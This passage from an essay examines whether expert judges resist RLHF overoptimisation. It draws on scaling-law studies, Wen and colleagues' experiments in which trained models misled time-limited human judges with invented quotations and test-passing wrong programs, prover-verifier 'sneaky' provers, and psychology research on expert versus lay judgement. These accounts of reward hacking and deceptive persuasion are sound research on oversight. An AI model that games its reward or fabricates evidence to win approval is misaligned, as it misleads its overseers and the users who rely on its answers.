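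### The gap that more labels close, and the one they leave open

More labels help the reward model predict the judge's approval more accurately, but they don't make the judge more likely to approve correct answers. That requires better judgement, either from an expert or from the same person with more time and better tools.

Most research on the gap between reward model and judge builds on *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Overoptimisation means training a model so hard for a high score that its real quality falls. Measuring this with people would have been too expensive, so the OpenAI researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised a language model against each, and checked the results with the original judge.

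The judge's score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller reward model's score kept climbing. One way they optimised was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. For this method, the judge's score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the choice of answers has moved from the model's original habits. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), and by twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after looking at values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, where it still held.

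Their analysis also shows why random error is the milder problem. Suppose the reward model's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed and equally variable. Then each extra point of score corresponds to half a point of quality on average. The other half is noise, but quality never falls as the score rises. Since quality did fall in the experiment, noise of this kind can't be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues mostly blame outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model will give longer answers higher scores even where extra length no longer helps.

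More labels gave higher peaks and less overoptimisation. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The expert's 200 labels in the $10,000 example are far below this threshold, so a reward model might learn almost nothing from them even if every one were correct. The threshold comes from models of the GPT-3 generation, and newer ones probably need fewer labels, since Cercola and colleagues got a modest benefit from 1,400. Still, the rule of thumb treats the first unit of information as being as useful as the thousandth, which is doubtful at very small budgets.

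At large budgets, the value of extra labels falls off steeply. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. They tested the part about labels with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M fitted the peak scores far better than M or √M did, though plain log M fitted almost as well. In the simplest form of the formula, going from 20,000 labels to 200,000 raises the gain by only about 11%.

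This is a good reason to spend the savings from a label-efficient algorithm on something other than more labels. It also limits how hard a developer should optimise. Under the formula, K should grow with log M, so in best-of-n sampling n can grow roughly in proportion to the number of labels. A developer who replaced 20,000 crowd labels with 200 expert ones would have to sample far fewer candidates to avoid overoptimisation.

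Aouad and colleagues also repeated the experiment with random errors that reversed 33.6% of the labels. The trend persisted, with a slightly looser fit. Extra labels therefore still helped despite random noise, much as the older theory predicts.

Overoptimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a formula Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also describes methods that train the language model directly on preference labels. Correcting for answer length didn't stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. GPT-4 was the judge in that experiment.

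In all these experiments the judge is right by definition, so they cannot measure the gap between the judge and the truth. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to win approval by only appearing to grasp a ball. A million more labels from the same people with the same view would have let the reward model predict their approval almost perfectly, but the hand would still not have grasped the ball.

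Label-efficient algorithms need fewer labels to learn a judge's preferences, including her mistaken ones. In the example of the smooth curves, 55% of lay readers prefer the false proof. Distinguishing that preference from chance takes about 400 independent labels, so a conventional reward model trained on a few dozen similar pairs might never learn it. If the tenfold saving applied here, an efficient algorithm would need only about 40.

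*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes a related point about answers that agree with the user instead of being true. Judges may reward such answers because they feel supportive, even when the judges don't share the user's belief. According to the paper, if the judges' bias is larger than the reward model's average error on pairs containing such answers, the direction of the bias determines which way optimisation shifts the model. With few labels, the error is large and can outweigh a small bias. As labels accumulate, the error shrinks, so smaller biases are enough to determine the direction of the shift.

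The DeepMind algorithm could make such biases harder to notice, because it chooses pairs by how much its 100 heads disagree. Once all the heads have learned to favour confident false proofs, they no longer disagree about them, so the algorithm is unlikely to send more such pairs to any evaluator, including experts. A developer who brings in experts late would have to choose some of the experts' pairs in another way.

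Stronger optimisation magnifies whatever the reward model has learned. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into a true part and a spurious part, such as a feature that judges happened to like in the training data. As optimisation gets stronger, the spurious part can dominate the choice of outputs. In the paper's example with two kinds of output, RLHF lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward seemed to predict well during training.

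### What a higher bar does against search

An expert's higher bar stops more wrong outputs, but training can keep trying new ones. If each wrong output passes with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n passes is

1 − (1 − q)^n

The crowdworker who accepts 40% of wrong answers is more likely than not to accept at least one after seeing two, while the expert who accepts 10% would have to see seven.

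| Chance that one wrong answer passes (q) | After 2 draws | After 7 draws | After 16 draws | After 100 draws | Draws for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 64% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 2 |
| 10% | 19% | 52% | 81% | over 99.9% | 7 |
| 1% | 2% | 7% | 15% | 63% | 69 |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | never |

If the judge is ten times as strict, the search has to be about ten times as long to get an error past it. That delay may be enough if training is short. But drawing ten times as many answers takes little compute, and by Gao and colleagues' measure it adds only about 2.3 to the KL divergence, when their own search reached about 10. A lower q therefore only delays the problem, because an unlimited search will eventually get any error past the judge unless the judge always catches it.

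These numbers depend on several assumptions, the first being that an expert's errors are independent. Imagine two experts who both accept 10% of wrong answers. Anna misses one wrong answer in ten at random, regardless of topic, while Ben catches every wrong answer in nine topics out of ten and none in the tenth. They would get the same score on an ordinary accuracy test. But if sixteen wrong answers are drawn for one question, Anna has an 81% chance of accepting at least one. Ben's chance is still 10%, because he accepts wrong answers only when the question falls in his weak topic.

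The formula also assumes that the judge sees every draw, which is true if she reviews answers one by one until she finds one she likes. In RLHF, the reward model scores most of the answers, and this reverses the comparison between the two experts. Anna's lapses have no pattern, so a reward model trained on enough of her labels learns that she nearly always rejects wrong answers. It gives them low scores, and a search for high-scoring answers won't find the kind she accepted by mistake. Ben's lapses are all in one topic, so the reward model learns to score wrong answers there as highly as right ones, and the language model can produce them without penalty. For training, a developer should prefer Anna, or pair Ben with someone who knows his weak topic.

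q may also change, because training changes the answers that the model writes. Suppose 90% of its wrong answers are plain and the expert accepts 5% of these, while the other 10% are polished and she accepts 55% of them. She then accepts 10% of all wrong answers. Suppose also that each round of training makes each kind of wrong answer more common in proportion to how often she accepts it. After one round, 55% of the wrong answers are polished and she accepts 33% of the total. After two rounds, 93% are polished and she accepts about half. At the start she accepted fewer wrong answers than the crowdworker did. Now she accepts more than the crowdworker did then, even though her standards haven't changed. Real training moves in smaller steps and also reinforces right answers, so the change should be slower where the model can find a right answer, but nothing in this calculation stops it on questions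 that the model can't answer.

When both outputs in a pair are wrong, the judge still has to pick one, and training pushes the model towards her choice. An expert may pick the answer with the less serious error, which is useful. But if she can't see the error in one of them, she will probably pick that one, and the label then rewards errors that are harder to spot. Letting her reject both would help, but the standard Bradley-Terry formula doesn't include that option.

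Gao and colleagues warn that their results might not hold for a model that actively manipulates the reward model, since their own models were too weak to do this. The same caution applies to the formula for search, which treats wrong answers as random draws. A model that could predict what a particular expert will miss would need fewer draws than the table shows.

Some errors have a q of almost zero. Anyone who checks the walking man's 33.33 km will reject it every time, however neat the working. The mathematician who remembers the corner at zero knows before she reads any proof of the claim about smooth curves that it is wrong. If she can't settle a claim in advance, she has to find the faulty step in each proof, and a long enough search over possible proofs will probably turn up one in which she misses it.

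## Experiments that train models against human judges

Researchers can test whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to catch by training a model for human approval and having people judge its answers to questions with known answers, before and after training. Wen and colleagues did this with about 150 hours of human evaluation. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) have since reported serious flaws in the training. Those flaws weaken Wen and colleagues' conclusions about RLHF much more than their findings about the judges.

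### A reading task and a programming task

The reading task came from QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,800 words). Each question had two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Three to five people working without a time limit had decided which was correct. The model picked an option and wrote an argument for it.

The programming task came from APPS, a set of algorithm problems. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the problem's tests (34 on average).

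Wen and colleagues trained models of about 7 billion parameters against three rewards. Two were reward models for reading. The task-specific one was trained to imitate people's verdicts on arguments about reading passages, and the general one to imitate the choices of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. They observed that their judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest APPS tests, defined as those the starting model's programs passed most often. This crude reward correlated with the judges' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63), and better than actual correctness did (0.49).

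The 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each reading answer, with the passage available. Reading 3,800 words takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary speed, so they could check only parts of the passage. The ten students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 freelancers and 20 students but dropped those who did badly in a practice round, such as people who agreed with whatever argument they read or who seemed to be copying from ChatGPT.

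The judges also had a financial incentive to be accurate. They earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading answer and $1.50 for a wrong one. For a verdict on a program, they earned between $1 and $9, depending on whether it was right and how confident they were. After a tenfold saving, a developer could afford roughly these judges at $5 a label.

The judges were skilled generalists and students working under a time limit, although the paper calls them experts. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary the judges' ability, so the experiment can't show whether better-qualified judges would have done better.

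### How the judges did before and after training

The judges assessed answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from the starting model or the trained one. They gave their confidence that each answer was correct, and confidence above 50% counted as approval.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Share of verdicts that were wrong | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
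| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose while correctness hardly changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell 1.8 points for the general reading reward. The false positive rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain their increase.

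With the task-specific reward, the judges ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on two-option questions, compared with 50% for random guessing. The margin of error for a sample of 250 is about six points either way, and probably larger here because the researchers reweighted the results, so the judges were probably worse than chance, but perhaps not by much. If about half of the model's answers were correct, the judges accepted 65% of the wrong answers and only about 48% of the right ones. The second figure is lower partly because "unsure" verdicts counted as rejections. Collecting more verdicts from judges like these would tend to confirm the wrong answer.

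Laziness doesn't explain the decline, because the freelancers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. A few gullible judges don't explain it either, since the error rate rose for 71% of the judges with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming. The programming result is the least certain of the three because it comes from only ten people and has a p-value of 0.049.

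Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers, as a judge who never made mistakes would. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the other rewards. In programming, this meant replacing a judge who ran two easy tests with one who ran all of them. The comparison supports paying for better judgement, but an expert with ten minutes would be more accurate than the first judge and less accurate than the second, and the experiment can't show by how much.

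### How wrong answers won approval

The judges explained their verdicts in writing. One reading question was about the effects of redirecting money to open-access journals, which are free to read. The starting model defended the wrong option with vague reasoning, while the trained model used invented quotations, including precise figures for the economic benefits to Britain and Australia. A judge responded to the trained model's argument that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

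The starting model also invented evidence, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical. The judges found the trained model's inventions more convincing. The starting model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and their logical errors were harder to see. Some used real but selectively chosen quotations, which a judge who checked would find in the passage.

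In programming, the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a judge wrote, while the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of a judge's tests, even though the judges wrote these tests after training had ended. The trained model's wrong programs also had more tangled logic and fewer of the obvious mistakes that judges looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. When judges couldn't follow a program, they relied on tests, and training had rewarded the model for passing simple ones. In one case, the judges found the error in a starting model's program that passed 58.3% of the official tests, but approved a trained model's program that passed only 26.8%.

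Subject knowledge would help with only some of these errors. Anyone can check whether a quotation appears in the passage by searching for it, so more time or better tools might be enough for that. Experience should matter more for judging programs. The students rarely tried large numbers or other complex inputs, which an experienced tester would probably try early. A senior programmer might also refuse to approve code that she couldn't follow.

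### The dispute over the training

Chandna and colleagues, who had planned to build on this work, reran the reading experiment with the original code. Their trained models chose the same option about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had published already chose option B 88.5% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to missing text. The code cut each passage to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. In a check they ran with GPT-4o, it rated 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to settle the question. The reward models were given none of the passage. Since the language model usually couldn't work out the answer and the reward model couldn't check it, training mainly taught the language model to sound right. The missing text probably also explains many of the invented quotations.

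The flaws in the programming task were smaller. The experiment's code truncated 30% to 35% of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suspect that the limit encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but they didn't test this.

They corrected and reran the reading experiment with the general reward. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that accepts longer texts, and had it reason before answering. They also gave the full passage to both the language model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%.

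Chandna and colleagues then removed the text again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Such a fall was their criterion for reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the reward, so by their own criterion the hacking had stopped while the text was still missing. This undercuts their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the hacking. The criterion is also too narrow to rule out persuasion, because a model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance may still be learning to make wrong answers more convincing. Finding out would require people to judge the answers, but the researchers didn't repeat the human evaluation. They also didn't rerun training with the task-specific or the programming reward.

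According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information on purpose, because human evaluation often works that way. The first author added that judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other information to check the arguments against, and that the paper never mentions the restrictions. That last point is slightly too strong, because a table in the paper's appendix lists the training inputs and includes no passage. But the paper doesn't explain the omission or mention the shortening.

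The reply is reasonable for the reward model, since a hurried judge also relies on only a fraction of the passage. It is much less convincing for the language model, because a developer who wanted correct answers would be unlikely to hide the text needed to find them, and Wen and colleagues had presented their training as standard practice.

Their results are therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF produces persuasive wrong outputs. They are more informative about questions a model can't answer, because the missing text created that situation. In the corrected run, the model could find the answers, and the same kind of reward made it more accurate. This fits the earlier argument that training favours whichever is easier, being right or hiding errors. A developer needs to know how many of its prompts the model can't answer, which neither experiment measures.

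The dispute doesn't change how the human judges performed on the answers they saw. They could read the whole passage and earned a bonus for being right, yet they accepted about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers. Even before RLHF, they accepted more than 40% of the models' wrong answers. Both figures matter to a developer paying for three-minute verdicts from capable generalists.

### Training a model to be wrong convincingly

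In another experiment, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained a model to mislead. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* used two OpenAI models and a set of school arithmetic problems. A large "prover" wrote solutions, and a much smaller "verifier" estimated whether they were correct. The prover was rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions, labelled as right or wrong, and then repeated the game.

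OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky solution is correct until it gives five times nine as 36. In the third round, it gives Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. The multiplication is correct, but the solution uses the wrong number from the question.

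Ten people judged the sneaky solutions, with one minute for each. They caught a fairly high share of the errors, but that share fell in later rounds. The prover had trained only against the small verifier, so it seems flaws that fool a weak model can also fool a hurried person. But the evidence is thin, since the judges saw the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues warn that learning or fatigue may have affected the results.

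The main human study was much larger, with 75 people and nearly 16,000 judgments, but it didn't include sneaky solutions. The judges had 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. When the researchers trained the prover only to reach the right final answer, its solutions became long and strange, and the judges made nearly twice as many errors on them. A model's work can become harder to judge even when the model isn't rewarded for persuading anyone. The judges' accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve.

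The helpful prover's solutions stayed as easy to judge as the starting model's, but its accuracy rose only about half as much as it did with training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes avoiding this loss by training one model to solve the problem and a second to rewrite the solution in a form that is easy to check. If this works on harder subjects, it could help non-experts judge more accurately at no extra cost per label. However, the game needs training problems with known answers, which are scarce in many fields where a developer would want an expert.

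Kirchner and colleagues also tested how well stronger judges resist optimisation, though the judges were AI models. They trained new sneaky provers against verifiers of different sizes. After the initial round, no prover fooled a verifier one-hundredth of its size within 8,000 training steps. Verifiers one-thousandth of the prover's size could still be fooled until the fourth round. But in the main game, a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself, although poorly chosen training settings may also explain the result.

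The verifiers that improved had learned from earlier tricks labeled with the correct verdicts. Human judges often lack such feedback, and those in the main study never found out whether their verdicts were right. A developer who hires experts could show them wrong answers that earlier judges had approved, which would cost little and might make the experts stricter.

### Judges who are harder to convince

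A sceptical judge may make models more dishonest. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded language models solely for changing a simulated listener's beliefs. It reports that, with a stubborn listener, invented claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six after 100 training steps. By then, the models' rate of using false information was nearly 100% with the stubborn listener, against 73% with a neutral one.

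Unlike a stubborn listener, who also resists the truth, an expert should accept a correct argument and reject an invented fact that she can check. The result is a reason to worry about experts who demand more evidence but don't have time to verify it. If a doctor prefers answers that cite clinical trials but never looks the trials up, training will reward citations whether or not the trials exist.

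More information can help evaluators where scepticism doesn't. *RLHS* (2025) trained a model on hindsight feedback, given after a simulation had shown where the model's advice would lead. In a study of Prolific participants, this model served users' real interests better than one trained with ordinary RLHF, and users also rated it higher in hindsight. This suggests that some labels are bad because evaluators are asked to judge too early. Experts would have the same problem whenever the results of the advice are hard to foresee.

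Two other studies found that training can increase approval or persuasion without a matching gain in truthfulness. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but misleading language also became more common. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that training conversational models specifically to persuade can make them substantially more persuasive. Neither study shows whether experts are harder to please or persuade.

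The direct test would be to train one model on experts' labels and another on crowdworkers' labels, then check both models' answers carefully. No such experiment appears to have been published. The closest is *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), a study of literary writing. In it, 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers compared short passages by AI models with passages by trained writers. Both the models and the writers were imitating well-known authors.

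When the models worked from instructions and examples alone, the expert readers preferred the AI's writing about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57%, based on the odds ratios in the paper. After the researchers trained ChatGPT on individual authors' complete works, the experts preferred the AI's writing 58% of the time and the general readers 70%. The gap between the two groups shrank from about 30 points to 12.

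The experts had earlier objected partly to habits such as clichés, which the training largely removed. Experts who recognise bad work by its surface could likewise lose their advantage if a model learned to avoid those signs. But this model was trained on the authors' books, not on readers' approval, and the experts were judging a matter of taste. They may have changed their preference because the writing had improved.

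## Experts and lay people judging the same text

A reader who can't follow an argument may still notice that it mentions brain scans or contains an equation. Psychologists have added such features to texts without improving the argument, then asked experts and lay people to rate the texts. Experts who know the subject a feature comes from usually aren't swayed by it, though even they sometimes accept empty explanations. Experts in other subjects seem to do little better than lay people.

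### Irrelevant neuroscience

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with an explanation. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that they have trouble switching to another person's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which repeats the finding. Some versions also mentioned brain scans and frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge, details that sound scientific but don't explain why the mistake happens.

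The judges were 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. According to Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, all three groups rated the good explanations higher than the bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations but not the experts', and it lowered the experts' ratings of good ones. The students presumably knew the vocabulary but not enough neuroscience to see that the additions were irrelevant. The student group was small, but the result suggests that having taken a course is not proof of expertise.

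The effect on lay people has held up fairly well. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild but highly significant effect. Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes*, tested the related claim that people prefer explanations with jargon from any more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation about biology. They did not find that general effect in three preregistered studies.

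Most of these experiments asked for ratings instead of comparisons. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, 255 people directly compared a good explanation with a bad one. According to *Idea Technology and Ideology*, they generally picked the good explanation, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience. Any reference to the brain had this effect, with or without jargon. So a side-by-side comparison doesn't protect lay judges when only the wrong answer looks scientific. The false proof about smooth curves has the same advantage over the correct two-line answer.

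Väth and colleagues repeated the rating experiment online with 430 people at six levels of expertise, from no high school diploma to postdocs, lecturers and professors in neuroscience and related fields. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise, and the experts rated bad explanations lower when they contained irrelevant neuroscience.

But the experts weren't clearly better at telling good explanations from bad ones. On a scale from −3 to +3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20 across all participants, and the researchers found no significant evidence that this gap widened with expertise. Some experts with years in academia rated explanations that only repeated the result +2 or +3. One possible reason is that the phenomena being explained came from psychology, so a neuroscientist could dismiss the brain scans without having thought much about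 the psychology.

Other experts did better in *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019), which recruited 580 people with graduate training in six sciences and philosophy. Väth and colleagues report that its expert participants gave good explanations an average of 1.53 and bad ones −0.66, a gap three times as wide. Ratings varied widely in both studies, so hiring one expert is risky even if experts are better on average.

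Measuring such differences also takes many judgements. Väth and colleagues had run a classroom version since 2008, in which 887 students each rated one explanation of the same finding. Results varied considerably from year to year, and a clear pattern emerged only after about 400 ratings. Contrary to the original result, students rated the good explanation higher without neuroscience (0.83 on a scale from −2 to +2) than with it (0.28). In the online study, the choice of finding affected ratings about as much as the quality of the explanation did. A developer who compares ten experts with ten crowdworkers on a few examples could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

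### Expertise in the subject and expertise elsewhere

Eriksson (2012, *The nonsense math effect*) recruited 200 people with postgraduate degrees through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdwork platform. They read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing among foragers and the other about how a criminal record affects job seekers. Eriksson added a sentence about a mathematical model to one of the two abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence included an equation whose symbols referred to nothing in the study. Participants rated the quality of each paper's research from 0 to 100.

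| Field of the reader's degree | Readers | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 points |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 points |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 points |

The two abstracts came from anthropology and sociology, so the social scientists were closer to the subject than the mathematicians and engineers. The equation still impressed the social scientists more. Knowing mathematics, the field the persuasive feature came from, apparently helped more than knowing the topic. General research experience didn't help either, because the effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

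Eriksson points out that people with science degrees may differ from the others in some way besides their mathematical training. The medical group is also too small to support a conclusion, since with 16 readers the margin of error is more than eight points either way. Readers were paid $0.50 for about five minutes' work, which may not have encouraged them to think hard about an equation.

Even so, the experiment suggests choosing expert evaluators whose knowledge covers every part of an answer. If a model supports medical advice with a statistical argument, a doctor who is weak in statistics may approve the answer because she is persuaded by a flawed argument. A statistician might catch the flaw but miss a dangerous dose. Training could exploit either gap, much as it would exploit Ben's weak topic in the earlier example.

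Trained professionals can judge a talk poorly when it is outside their own subject. For *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973), Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor to speak about mathematical game theory and its use in the education of physicians. They introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority in the field, and coached him to deliver contradictions, invented words and irrelevant remarks with warmth and humour. The 55 audience members included psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators. Most of their questionnaire answers were favourable, and most of the audience said the talk had stimulated their thinking.

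The study had no lay audience and no meaningful lecture for comparison, so it can't show that the professionals were as easy to fool as anyone else. Peer and Babad (2014) later showed the original recording to students, who also rated it favourably but, when asked directly, did not believe they had learned much. Some of the praise for Dr Fox was probably for being entertaining. Preference labels could have the same problem, because a judge asked which answer she prefers may choose one she enjoyed but wouldn't vouch for.

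Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) compared lay people, experts in the subject and experts from other fields in *Generics in science communication*. They showed 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine, such as that statins reduce the risk of major cardiovascular events, to 192 people without graduate degrees and 240 with them. Psychologists and biomedical researchers judged such claims more cautiously than lay people did. Experts from other fields didn't differ detectably from lay people, but a modest difference could have gone unnoticed because there were only about 39 of these experts, in two groups that each fell short of the target of 33.

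The conclusions came from leading journals, and no answer key showed how far each one applied, so caution can't be taken as accuracy. Across all the groups, adding "might" or "the study suggests" lowered a claim's credibility rating by 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Training a model on such judgements would slightly reward it for leaving out a justified "might". Putting the claim in the past tense, which also makes it narrower, raised its rating by 0.05 points.

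Sometimes expertise in the relevant subject doesn't help. *Uncertainty in experts' judgments exposes the vulnerability of research reporting anecdotes* concludes that experts on animal cognition were no better than lay people at explaining anecdotes about animals' mental abilities. Researchers can rarely find out what an animal was thinking in a reported incident, so years of work may give them little feedback on such judgements. Experts who judge business strategy or predictions about distant events could also lack feedback.

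Experts may also fail to notice when a question falls outside their own subject. *How to Minimize the Impact of Experts’ Non-rational Beliefs on Their Judgments* argues that experts are especially prone to believe they are less biased than other people. If so, telling them to skip questions they aren't qualified to judge, as Ouyang and colleagues generally told their contractors, won't be enough. A developer would do better to test each expert on questions with known answers, including some from neighbouring subjects.

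### Stories, translations and deliberate errors

Early studies of machine-written text usually found that experts were better judges than lay people. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (2021), Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer asked crowdworkers and English teachers to rate short stories by people and by GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The teachers gave the human stories higher scores, while the crowdworkers' scores did not distinguish the two. The crowdworkers did better when they saw a human story and a machine story together. This suggests that when the difference in quality is obvious, direct comparison can make up for some lack of expertise.

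*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) reported a similar gap in translation. Crowdworkers had rated some machine translations at least as highly as human ones. Professional translators, who saw the whole document and marked each error, clearly preferred the human translations and ranked the machine systems differently. Professionals who only gave scores largely agreed with those who marked errors, so the difference seems to come more from the judges than from the error marking.

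Neither study involved a model trained to win the judges' approval. The machine text was also weak by later standards, and teachers or translators could often reject it for clumsy writing alone.

To separate style from correctness, Wu and Aji (*Style Over Substance*, 2023) had GPT-4 write answers with particular flaws, such as factual errors, bad grammar or too little detail, and asked crowdworkers, experts and language models to compare them. Overall, answers with factual errors did better than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. When Wu and Aji asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language, the language models' judgements improved but the crowdworkers' did not improve significantly, presumably because they still couldn't see the errors.

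### Literary readers before and after fine-tuning

As language models improved, general readers began to prefer their writing to that of trained human writers. In a blind *New York Times* quiz, more than 86,000 readers compared passages by people and by AI, and 54% preferred the AI's. Chakrabarty and colleagues, who cite the quiz, tested whether expert readers would also prefer AI writing.

The experts came from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing, and the general readers came from Prolific. Each passage was at most 450 words and imitated one of 50 prize-winning authors. The AI models and the human writers worked from the same instructions, which included 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and an outline of the passage's content.

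Readers compared two passages without knowing which came from a person. To judge writing quality, they picked the better-written one. To judge style, they also saw the author's original passage and picked the closer imitation. They had to justify each choice in two or three sentences with evidence from the text, which probably discouraged careless clicking.

The researchers then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages it would have to imitate. Fine-tuning means further training on a narrower set of examples. The table adds the results for style to the earlier figures for writing quality. Each percentage is the share of choices that favored the AI's text, and the percentages before fine-tuning are calculated from the paper's odds ratios.

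| Readers and question | AI with instructions and excerpts only | AI after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, writing quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, writing quality | 57% | 70% |
| Experts, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

Most of the experts' initial resistance disappeared on both questions. On style, the gap between experts and lay people shrank from 22 points to 6. On writing quality, the experts preferred the AI only modestly, at 58%, with a margin of error from about 52% to 63%.

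Results from an AI-writing detector may help explain why the experts changed their minds. The detector flagged 97% of the passages written before fine-tuning and 3% of those written after. Before fine-tuning, the more strongly it flagged a passage, the less likely the experts were to choose it, while general readers were much less sensitive. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of this link among the experts, or about 25% when combined with two other measured features of style. So the experts were mostly reacting to something else that the detector had also picked up.

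Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reduced the machine-like habits instead of merely hiding them. Sounding less mechanical makes a literary passage better, but removing the signs of careless work from a false proof doesn't make it correct.

The experts also agreed with one another more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.41 on writing quality before fine-tuning and the general readers scored 0.08. More votes from general readers would average out random error and measure their taste more precisely, but would not bring the result closer to the experts' verdict, because the general readers leaned towards the AI. If each of them independently had a 57% chance of choosing the AI passage, a majority of 101 would choose it about 92% of the time. On the same assumption of independence,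 a majority of three experts would choose the human passage about 82% of the time.

Whether to trust the experts or the general readers depends on the intended audience. A publisher who wants to sell novels might reasonably trust the general readers, while a literary magazine might trust the experts. The experts had also written the human passages, though none judged their own. They may have favoured the habits of writers with similar training, which would have raised their support for the human passages both before and after fine-tuning.

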